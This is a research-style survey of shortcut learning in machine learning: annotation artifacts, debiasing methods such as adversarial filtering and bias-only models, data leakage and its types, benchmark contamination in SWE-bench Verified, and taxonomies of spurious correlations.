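Some correlations are worth keeping. People are usually happy to receive a gift, for example, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume they are. Ordinary text leaves most of its context unstated, so a model that never learned such defaults would be worse at understanding it.

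Schwartz and Stanovsky's other evidence is that researchers have repeatedly filtered a dataset until models did badly, only for larger models to do well within a year or two. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. They see an arms race in which larger models find subtler cues, but higher scores alone don't distinguish this from models getting better at the task.

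Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calculates how unusual a balanced language would have to be. Let β₊ be the share of positive opinions that people express without negation, as in "was great" rather than "wasn't disappointing", and let β₋ be the same share for negative opinions. Negation carries no information about the opinion only if β₊ = β₋. Positive adjectives appear in a share β₊ of the positive opinions and 1 − β₋ of the negative ones, so they carry no information only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when

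$$\beta_+ = \beta_- = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Positive adjectives would be equally common in positive and negative opinions only if people phrased half of their opinions with a negation. If they do so only 10% of the time, positive adjectives appear in 90% of positive opinions and 10% of negative ones, even though nobody has distorted the data.

Eisenstein suggests asking whether changing a word would change the label. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the opinion, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link with "pizza" is the one to remove, because other reviewers may dislike pizza, while "amazing" will rarely be negative. Counting words and labels can't distinguish the two cases, so someone who knows what the words mean and what the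 task is has to do it.

Negation is a hard case for Eisenstein's criterion. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the label, so the criterion doesn't single it out as a cue to remove. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features like negation, which affect the label but don't determine it alone. According to the paper, the second type is more common in language tasks. A model should use these features, but not base its decision on them alone.

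The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different purposes. Gardner and colleagues themselves say that using "amazing" is helpful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. Their standard is useful for a test of language understanding, where a shortcut through single words would make the results misleading. For a product, Eisenstein's question is the better guide, since applying it would mean removing "cat" as a sign of contradiction and keeping "amazing" as a sign of praise.

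### Filtering out the easy examples

The two main remedies for annotation artifacts differ in how much a developer must know in advance. One of them, adversarial filtering, needs no list of artifacts. *SWAG* (2018) introduced it for multiple-choice questions. A machine generated many wrong answers, and a filter kept those that models couldn't easily recognize by their style. As *HellaSwag* (2019) describes the method, each round splits the data at random, and people finally remove wrong answers that seem realistic. *WinoGrande* (2019) proposed AFLite, a version that needs less computation and works on existing datasets. AFLite, whose side effects Phang and colleagues measured, repeatedly discards the examples that simple classifiers find easy.

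Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, filter a dataset by removing examples that simple classifiers tend to predict correctly. They first train a large model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn the other examples into input for the classifiers. Each example's score is the share of classifiers not trained on it that predict its label correctly. They remove a batch of the highest-scoring examples each round and stop when too few examples score above a threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

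Le Bras and colleagues applied this to SNLI with RoBERTa as the large model and kept 92,000 of 550,000 training examples. For comparison, they also trained on a random selection of the same size.

| | All of SNLI | Random selection | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

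The hypothesis became much less informative, but 48.5% accuracy is still well above the one third expected from guessing if the three labels remained equally common. People's accuracy also fell by ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for good reasons.

Milder filtering, which kept 182,000 examples, improved results on HANS. This test includes hypotheses that use only words from the premise but don't follow from it. For example, "the cat chased the dog" doesn't follow from "the dog chased the cat". On the three types of such pairs, accuracy rose from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%. Training on a random selection of the same size lowered accuracy on all three. On other tests of particular reasoning skills, the filtered data sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt.

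Gururangan and colleagues warned that filtering can create a new artifact. If someone removes all contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so it becomes evidence against contradiction. Filtering also discards useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. They thought it might be better to balance artifacts across labels.

### Training beside a biased model

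The second remedy keeps all the data but requires knowledge of the artifact. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model that sees just the artifact, such as the words that the two sentences share. They then freeze it and train the main model on the combined prediction

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

where p contains the main model's probabilities for the labels and b those of the bias-only model. For actual use, they discard the bias-only model.

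Suppose a pair contains "nobody", and the bias-only model therefore gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the untrained main model gives each label a third. The combined prediction is then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. During training, the push on the main model's score for the correct label equals one minus the combined probability of that label. If the pair is a contradiction, the push is only 0.2, because the bias-only model already gives the correct label a high probability. If it is an entailment, the push is 0.9. In ordinary training, the push would be 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the artifact gives the wrong answer.

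The combination is correct in theory if the artifact and the rest of the input are independent given the label. When the researchers broke this assumption in synthetic data, the main model learned to detect when the artifact was unreliable and predict against it. They fixed this by having the main model compute a weight g(x) on log b for each example. The weight can shrink to zero, in which case the main model learns the artifact itself, so they sometimes added a penalty to prevent that.

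The simple combination raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9%, but lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. Giving more weight to examples that the bias-only model got wrong did slightly better, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MultiNLI. But in another synthetic dataset, where an added token usually ruled out one of the three labels, ordinary training reached 68.1%, reweighting 70.4% and the combination 77.3%. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example in that dataset, so reweighting gave nearly all of them about the same weight.

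Their largest gain came on questions about images, where the usual answer to a type of question differed between training and test. The weighted version scored 52.1% with the penalty and 48.7% without it, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, which makes the 52.1% figure optimistic.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared a related combination of two models with newer methods. The combination raised accuracy on out-of-distribution inference tests from 62.4% to 69.7% but lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.9% to 83.8%. The paper's own method reached 75.6% on the out-of-distribution tests and 84.6% on MultiNLI. It finds exceptions to the artifact by looking for examples a small model gets wrong, then mixes their internal representations into those of ordinary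 examples with the same label. This method doesn't need a list of artifacts, but it does need exceptions for every label.

### Preferences between answers

Developers also train language models on *preference data*, in which a rater sees two answers to a request and chooses the better one. Raters may favour an answer because it is longer, is neatly formatted or comes first. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) classes such cues, along with word overlap in inference tasks, as structural biases, and separates them from stereotypical biases, such as associating nurses with women. This division sorts cues by content and doesn't show whether a cue came from the raters' choices or from the text itself. That origin determines whether relabeling can help.

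When raters compare existing answers, their preferences for length or position are label bias. A simple model makes the difference between the two clear. Let q be an answer's quality and ℓ its length, and let s be 1 if answer A comes first and −1 if it comes second. Suppose the log-odds that a rater chooses A over B are

$$(q_A - q_B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B) + \pi s$$

If the position bias π is 0.4, the first of two equally good and equally long answers wins about 60% of the time. If raters judge every pair in both orders, averaging the log-odds across the two orders cancels π, so relabeling removes this bias even when its size is unknown.

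The length term remains because an answer is just as long in either position. Removing it requires raters who follow different instructions, or pairs of answers of equal length. Some users want the detail that a longer answer provides, so length, like "amazing" and unlike "pizza", may be worth keeping, depending on the task.

Annotation artifacts arise when someone writes an answer so that it will win or lose a comparison. Feng and colleagues built their training data this way. For each of 15,388 items, GPT-4o wrote a sound line of reasoning, and a model then rewrote it to rely on a particular bias. The sound version is always the preferred one. If the rewriting leaves any other trace, such as a certain phrase or length, that trace also predicts which answer loses. Relabeling wouldn't help, because new raters would still prefer the sound version.

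Their training method scores an answer by its average log-probability per word fragment, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more fragments. With ΔS as the score of the sound version minus that of the biased one, it minimizes

$$-\lambda \log \sigma(\Delta S) + (1-\lambda)\,\max(0,\; \delta - \Delta S)^2$$

where σ is the logistic function. The first term rewards the model for ranking the sound version higher. The second continues to push the two apart until the gap reaches δ.

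With the language model LLaMA-2-13B, the method reached 95.9% on HANS, compared with 86.1% for the best competing method, but HANS was also one of the sources of the training items. On two tests from other sources, the method had a smaller lead over the best competitor on StereoSet (67.2% against 64.0%) and no lead on WinoBias (49.6% against 50.7%). A stricter test of such data would have people or a different model write the biased answers for the test set.

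## Is leakage a kind of shortcut?

Feng and colleagues took some of their model's training items from HANS and also tested the model partly on HANS. A high score on such a test may reflect help that the model won't have in real use. Data analysts call this *leakage*. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, define it as the introduction of information about the target, the thing to be predicted, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The 2012 journal version recommends managing data to separate learning from prediction.

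Later writers have drawn the boundary in different places. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* describes leakage as information from the test set influencing training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collect, sample or preprocess data. By this definition, every leak involves a spurious correlation, and a model that uses that correlation has taken a shortcut. Some of their own examples fit this definition better than others.

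### Eight types under three heads

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The last column of the table is a tally from their running list of 41 papers that report such errors. Some papers report several types.

| Head | Type | What goes wrong | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data | 14 |
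| | Joint preprocessing | Steps such as filling in missing values use the test data too | 10 |
| | Joint feature selection | Researchers choose features by how well they predict the label in all the data | 9 |
| | Duplicates | The same case appears in both parts | 4 |
| Illegitimate features | No subtypes | An input gives the outcome away | 7 |
| Test set does not represent the question | Temporal leakage | The model learns from data later than the cases it has to predict | 4 |
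| | Dependent samples | Related cases, such as two images of one patient, fall on both sides of the split | 11 |
| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population that the claim covers | 6 |

Feature selection illustrates the first category. Suppose a researcher has 40 patients and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements that are no better than coin flips. By chance, about 11 will agree with the diagnosis in at least 30 of the 40 patients. If the researcher picks those 11 before splitting the patients into training and test halves, each will be right about three times in four in the test half too, but only half the time on new patients.

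A model that relies on a shortcut passes a properly run in-distribution test, whereas this kind of leak makes the test invalid. Another 40 patients from the same hospital would expose the coin flips, but a model that relied on the hospital's scanner would do as well on the new patients as before.

The second category covers features that a model should not have for its task, such as whether a patient takes a drug prescribed for the disease the model is supposed to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan don't subdivide this category because deciding which features are legitimate takes knowledge of the particular problem.

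In the third type of leakage, the test may be clean but measure something other than what the paper claims. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Suppose that 80% of cases are clear and a model gets 95% of these right, but only 60% of the borderline ones. Its accuracy on everyone is 88%, but its accuracy on a test without borderline cases is 95%. No misleading cue is involved, so "spurious relationship" is too narrow a definition for this type. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. They include it because they think it has the same cause and effect as other leakage, but it clearly shares only the effect, an overestimate of performance.

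### The survey and the civil war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews from 17 fields that together identified errors in 294 scientific papers using machine learning. Their earlier count, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), was 329. By May 2024, their running list of the same title, from Princeton University, had reached 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

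These totals don't measure how common leakage is. The reviews are not a random sample, and most looked only at the papers' text, not their code, so Kapoor and Narayanan call their result a lower bound. One review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 648. The totals also depend on which errors count. For one review of 62 radiology papers, the 2022 table lists all 62 as affected, while the running list has 16.

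In their civil war study, Kapoor and Narayanan went further by correcting the errors and rerunning the analyses. Political scientists had begun to predict civil wars from information such as a country's GDP, poverty rate and form of government. Several papers reported that complex models such as random forests did this far better than logistic regression, a much older method. Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models performed better.

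Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values. A fourth paper, from 2019, used proxies for the outcome as features. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's, the complex models' advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

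A lead of 0.01 would be hard to interpret anyway. Nine of the 12 papers included no significance tests or error margins for comparing models. In one of them, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% confidence interval around a reported AUC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

Some methods for filling in missing values estimate them from all the other columns, including the outcome. If an estimated poverty rate is higher for years when a war broke out, it carries information about the outcome into the features. A model can learn this pattern from the training data and use it on the test data. Preprocessing the training and test data together can therefore create a shortcut as well as spoil the test, so the first category includes more than measurement errors. Logistic regression also benefited from leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex models overfitted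 to the spurious correlations more easily. That can produce a false ranking of the models as well as inflated scores.

### A feature recorded after the outcome

Hospitals assign diagnostic billing codes to each stay and finalize them only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three standard models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and 2.0% of them ended in death. The models reached AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of each patient's record. The codes with the highest odds ratios included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

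Ramadan and colleagues split the admissions by date and removed from the test set any patient who also appeared in training. These steps gave no protection, because the codes were just as informative in the test records as in the training records.

This leak is fully a shortcut, because the rule relies on a link that holds in the archive but disappears when the model is used. When a patient arrives, nobody has yet entered a code for cardiac arrest. The cue is therefore missing for everybody, whereas grass in the background of a photo can wrongly suggest a cow. A model that relies on the code would rate nearly every new patient as safe.

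Ramadan and colleagues examined 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor to see how often researchers make this mistake. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 (40.2%) used codes from the same stay, despite explicit warnings in the databases' documentation. They suspect that private datasets are no better, but have no evidence.

The size of the effect depends on the feature. Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, predicted which COVID-19 patients would be admitted to intensive care. One feature was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after admission. Without it, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of predicted admissions that were correct fell from 49% to 17%.

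Their main target was a study whose model predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, with an AUC of 0.870. Five of the model's six most important features were common drugs for high blood pressure. The developers had validated the model on data from the following year, but those records also included the drugs.

This case is less simple than the billing codes, because a prescription can be on record before the date of the prediction. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues suspect that the model may have been identifying people who already had high blood pressure but no diagnosis in their file. If so, it might stay accurate in use and still be worthless, since a doctor who sees the prescription can infer the condition. The prescription is therefore not a legitimate input for a study of who will fall ill, even when it is available. Deleting the drug columns may not be enough,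 because the model could still identify these patients from their visits and tests. Excluding people who already take the drugs would be a more thorough repair.

The chest drain in an X-ray is a similar cue in a picture, since it too follows the diagnosis.

### Duplicates across the split

Duplicates differ from all this. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of new cases right and a share *m* of cases it has already seen in training. If a fraction *d* of the test set consists of duplicates, the test reports

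$$(1-d)\,a + d\,m$$

If 20% of the test examples also appear in the training data, a model that is right on 70% of new examples and 100% of the duplicates scores 76%. Deleting the duplicates from the test set lowers the score to 70% but doesn't change the trained model. The model may have learned a sensible rule and also memorized some examples.

The error can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a second model has memorized less and is right on 72% of new cases and 75% of familiar ones. It scores 72.6% on the contaminated test, lower than the first model, so a developer would choose the first model even though the second is better on new cases.

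When one class is rare, researchers may copy its examples to balance the data, which is called oversampling. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same example can accidentally end up in both the training and test sets. They can avoid this by splitting first and oversampling only the training set.

### One patient on both sides

Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study on predicting gene mutations from tissue images. Its claim was about new patients, but the researchers tested the model on images of patients who were also in the training data.

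Suppose 100 patients contribute 10 images each, and half of the patients have the mutation. If a researcher puts a random fifth of the images in the test set, a given test image has less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming from a patient with no images in training. A model could then learn to recognize each patient's tissue and recall whether that patient has the mutation. It would score close to 100% on the test but 50% on new patients.

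Here the score is inflated and the learned rule is bad, but the split did not cause the bad rule. When there are few patients and several images of each, a model can lower its training error by recognizing the patient, whichever test set the researcher chooses. A grouped split, which keeps all images of one patient on the same side, reveals this problem but does not fix it. Training on more patients, or on fewer images of each, might fix it.

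Geva and colleagues applied the same idea when they split their data by annotator. Proteins in the same family also resemble each other, so researchers need to keep each family on one side of the split. Grouping only works when the relationships are known, and Kapoor and Narayanan consider the general problem hard because researchers often don't know how their cases depend on each other.

Dependence between training and test data is not always an error. If a clinic wants a model to monitor patients who are already in the training data, a test on new images of those patients measures the performance the clinic needs.

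### Why robust training is the wrong repair

A developer who finds a leaked feature should remove it. This loses no usable information, since the feature won't exist when the model makes its prediction. Reweighting would need patients with a code for brain death who left the hospital alive, and there are unlikely to be many. An invariance penalty, a training term that increases the loss when predictions depend on a named cue, would at best make the model ignore a column that the developer could have left out.

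The fix for duplicates and dependent samples is to split the data again. No training method can correct the score, because the fault is in the test set. Leakage may even affect robust training more than ordinary training, because developers usually choose its settings by comparing held-out scores, and settings that help the model memorize will score higher on a leaky held-out set.

The hard part is detecting a leak. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues write that no statistical method can identify leakage, so researchers must understand how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. Statistics can still raise suspicion, as when lists of important features revealed the blood pressure drugs and the code for brain death, but someone has to know what the features mean.

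Checking dates doesn't always rule out leakage. US hospital records flag conditions that were present on admission, but staff assign the flag after they have assigned the codes, so using it to choose codes can still cause leakage. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the computer system stored each entry. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about their split, their features and their test population, but admit that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

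Leaked information is harder to remove from images than from tables, because there is no column to delete. *Data Leakage*, from the documentation of the software tool DataEval, describes a display overlay burned into pictures of targets. A model can learn to rely on the overlay instead of the target, and will then fail on pictures without it. Cropping helps only if the overlay lies apart from the target. If the two overlap, the developer may need pictures taken without the overlay.

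### Available today, unreliable tomorrow

Many shortcuts use cues that will still be present when the model is used. For example, a new photograph of a cow will often show grass too, and every new X-ray will come from some scanner. Using these cues requires no information from the future or from the test set. The score on a clean split is a fair estimate of performance on similar data, although it may not predict performance in other places or later years.

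Diagnostic codes from earlier visits show how an unstable cue differs from a leaked one. Ramadan and colleagues accept these codes for conditions such as diabetes, provided that nobody edits them later in a dispute over payment. The codes are available at admission, but they are not necessarily stable. In October 2015, US hospitals switched to a new edition of the coding system, so a model trained on the old codes would have received unfamiliar ones, even without any leakage. Deleting all earlier diagnoses would throw away medical evidence, so a developer would do better to translate the codes, as Ramadan and colleagues did, or retrain on newer records. Developers have to weigh what an unstable cue contributes now against the errors it may cause later, whereas they can simply remove a leaked feature because it contributes nothing once the model is in use.

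Some writers draw the line between leakage and shortcuts elsewhere. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) calls it a gray area when developers build in domain knowledge that may not hold in the future. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues cite patient ID numbers as a classic leak, since patients of a cancer hospital may have similar numbers. But a new patient at that hospital would get a similar number too, so the cue is available and works as long as the model is used at the same hospitals. It is more like a hospital's mark on an X-ray than a billing code from after the patient's death. Deleting it is still sensible, because it contains no medical information.

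Kapoor and Narayanan list Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models under sampling bias because the models failed at other hospitals, but they also describe failure to generalize to a different population as a related but distinct limitation. Which applies depends on what a paper claims. By their definition, a paper has leakage if it claims that its model detects pneumonia in general, but not if it claims this only for the hospitals it tested. Narrowing the claim would remove the leakage, but the model would still use the shortcut.

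### Test items in the training text

Large language models learn from so much public text that it may include the tests developers later use to evaluate them. Researchers call this *contamination*. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. For each task, a model receives a problem description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

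OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this from the task's identifier alone. This resembles an extreme partial-input baseline, since nobody could work out a repair from an identifier. GPT-5 had the correct answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

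OpenAI also found faulty tests. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass these tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

Leakage and flawed tests make each other worse. Some tests require a name or parameter that the task description never mentions, so a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that writes a correct solution without having seen it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an unstated parameter and the software version that introduced it.

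Contamination most resembles duplicates, the fourth type in Kapoor and Narayanan's first category, because the same problem and solution appear in both training and test data. When the model has learned about a repair from release notes, temporal leakage is the closer match, since the notes were written after the code the model has to fix. As with other duplicates, a model that recalls familiar repairs may also fix new bugs by sound methods, but the contaminated score doesn't measure how well it does so.

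The usual repair is difficult because developers can't remove the tasks from a model that has already learned from them, and retraining would be expensive. They have to replace the test instead. OpenAI recommended privately written tasks and, in the meantime, a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The main faults were overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading instructions, and tests that let unfinished fixes pass. These faults also distort the scores of models that have never seen the tasks.

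## How do later shortcut taxonomies divide the same cases?

Torralba and Efros's four types describe how people assemble a dataset. They don't cover duplicates in the test set, or cases where two models trained on the same pictures rely on different cues. Later taxonomies cover some of these cases because they classify by other criteria, such as the rule a model learns or the stage at which a project goes wrong. Other researchers have asked why a model relies on one cue over another, which divides the cases differently again.

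### By the rule a model learns

Geirhos and colleagues start with every decision rule a model could follow and eliminate rules with successive tests. Most rules fail on the training data itself. In the task with stars and moons, for example, answering "star" whenever a white pixel appears fails because both shapes contain white pixels. Other rules, such as memorizing each picture, work on the training images but fail on new images of the same kind. Geirhos and colleagues call the features behind these rules overfitting features. Shortcuts also work on new images of the same kind but fail out of distribution, where the intended rule still works.

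Whether a rule counts as a shortcut or as the intended rule depends on the out-of-distribution test. Moving the shapes without resizing them breaks the location rule but not the rule that counts white pixels, and resizing them without moving them does the reverse. A model can therefore pass one such test and still rely on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues encountered this problem when two collections of X-rays shared the same misleading difference in patients' positions.

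Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish shortcut opportunities in the data from the way a model combines features. In their example, standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is real evidence about an animal, so the fault is that the networks ignore shape. The 2011 framework has no category for this fault, because all four of its types are faults in the data. Deleting texture from the training images would discard evidence, whereas adding images in which texture and shape disagree would penalize a rule that uses texture alone.

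However, this scheme doesn't classify cues by where they came from. Grass behind a cow, a hospital's mark and the word "not" all belong to the same class once a model relies on them, so the class doesn't show which data to collect.

### By the stage of the project

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, imagine two colleagues with what looks like the same problem. One has a model that misses heart attacks more often in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other colleague's model, trained on people's ratings of job applicants, rarely recommends women. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the new ratings are as biased as the old ones.

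To distinguish such cases, Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but a model that reflects them does harm | Representations of words associate "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | The sample contains too little of some part of the population | About 45% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and 1% from China |
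| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for which the same input means different things | A general language tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression |
| Learning bias | Choices in training widen gaps in performance | Making a model more compact costs most accuracy on rare kinds of example |
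| Evaluation bias | The benchmark doesn't represent the people the model will serve | Dark-skinned women appear in 4.4% of the images in the face benchmark IJB-A |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its purpose | Courts use a prediction of future crime to help decide the length of a sentence |

They describe data collection as a chain of functions. A function s draws a sample from the population, and r and t turn the qualities of interest, X and Y, into recorded features X′ and labels Y′. Collecting more data in the same way changes only the sample. That can help if the sample contained too few women with heart attacks, but not if t produces unfair ratings.

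For faults in the data, this scheme is often coarser than the 2011 one. Selection bias and negative set bias both become representation bias. Label bias and much of capture bias become measurement bias, although relabelling corrects only label bias. The scheme is more useful for faults in later stages, such as evaluation. On IJB-A, for example, a system that failed on every picture of a dark-skinned woman could still score 95.6%, and no correction to its training data would make this failure visible in the benchmark score.

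Aggregation bias also covers a case that the 2011 types handle badly, in which the same brightness means different things on two scanners. Suresh and Guttag warn that making predictions independent of group membership is unlikely to fix aggregation bias. Training a model to ignore the scanner would remove information the model needs. But the scanner problem is also measurement bias, because the method of measurement differs between groups, and correcting the recorded values would solve it too. Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories overlap, and they deliberately offer no checklist of remedies.

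Some of these harms involve no shortcut. If pregnant patients make up only 5% of a medical dataset, a model may do worse on them just because it has few examples to learn from.

### By the origin of the correlation

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues sort correlations into world-induced and sampling-induced ones.

The difference determines how much of a link better sampling can remove. Suppose 80% of waterbirds are near water at any given time, and a search engine that favours typical pictures raises the share to 95%. A representative sample would only bring it back to 80%. To remove the rest of the link between waterbirds and water, a developer would have to make the dataset deliberately unrepresentative, for example by collecting as many waterbirds on land as on water. The 2011 framework has no type for this remaining link, because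 all four of its types are ways a dataset can misrepresent something.

Steinmann and colleagues divide sampling-induced correlations into accidental and intentional ones. Researchers create intentional ones in test datasets such as Waterbirds, and companies can plant them as watermarks to prove that a model is theirs. Attackers plant them to build a *backdoor*. For example, they add a few training images that contain a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and label them all "horse". The trained model behaves normally on images without the patch but answers "horse" for any image that has it.

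Such a cue can be dangerous without being strongly correlated with the label. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, including 1,000 real horses without a patch and 100 other pictures with a patch and the label "horse". Every image with a patch is labelled "horse", but most images labelled "horse" have no patch, so the correlation is only 0.29. Steinmann and colleagues define correlation symmetrically, so their definition doesn't distinguish how well the patch predicts the label from how well the label predicts the patch.

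Intent also affects whether a test can show how often a shortcut will mislead a model. The backgrounds of future bird photos depend on where people photograph birds, so a developer can estimate how often they will mislead. Accuracy on ordinary images gives no such estimate for the patch, because an attacker chooses when to show it. The attack is also partly a labelling fault, because correct relabelling would fix the 100 poisoned pictures but would not remove the source tags on PASCAL's horses.

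### By groups within the data

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mainly sorts methods. It distinguishes those that manipulate the data, improve the model's internal representation or change the learning strategy, and groups the rest under special settings such as reinforcement learning. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, also promises a fine-grained taxonomy of methods. This helps readers find a method, but it doesn't match methods to types of shortcut.

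The 2024 version also lists limited data, unequal groups and sampling noise as sources of spurious correlations. Sampling noise means that a cue and a label can go together by chance in a small sample. Steinmann and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that drawing the sample introduces no further errors. Sampling noise should be listed separately, because collecting more data in the same way weakens a chance correlation but not one caused by a biased procedure.

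The most debated part of the survey is its definition. In the 2024 version, a spurious attribute a is "non-predictive" of the label y and occurs with more than one label in the training data. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, and the matching measure of failure is the average loss on the worst group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}} = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y) \mid g\right]$$

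Steinmann and colleagues' objection that a spurious cue can match the label perfectly applies here. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, each background occurs with only one label, so the definition excludes this case. Worst-group accuracy can miss it too, because only two groups remain in the training data and a rule that uses only the background classifies both perfectly. The rule's worst-group accuracy would be 100% on held-out images from the same two groups, but zero on the usual test set with all four groups.

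The objection is correct, but it applies more to the formal definition than to the idea behind it. Both versions of the survey also explain that these features are spurious because their link with the label tends to change when the data change, which covers the perfect case. The formal definition would cover it too if it counted groups over the situations in which people will use the model, instead of over the training set.

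Treating the perfect case separately still makes some sense, because reweighting fails there. But reweighting can also fail when a cue meets the definition, as grass does in a collection that has pictures of empty grass but no cows away from grass. A developer learns more by counting the pictures in each of the four combinations of cow and grass, present or absent, than by asking whether the cue meets the definition.

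### Predictive cues and available cues

The schemes so far do not predict which of several cues a model will use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a cue that influence this. Its *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability* is whatever makes a model use it more than its predictivity would justify.

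They created artificial data with an intended cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was usually less reliable. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its values by a constant. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large as the intended cue, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and this bias increased with network depth. It was also greater in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

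Size had a similar effect in pictures. Each image showed a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less well. In another experiment, with Waterbirds, the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background did so. The network's accuracy depended on the background far more than the best possible classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy on birds in misleading scenes.

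A developer can therefore weaken a shortcut without changing the correlation, for instance by cropping pictures more closely around the bird. A developer who only counted groups would miss this option, because cropping does not change the counts.

Hermann and colleagues also derive how the two influences trade off in a simple network with one hidden layer. Let a₁ and a₂ be the sizes of two cues, and let μ₁ and μ₂ measure how well they separate the classes. The network favours the larger cue if

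$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

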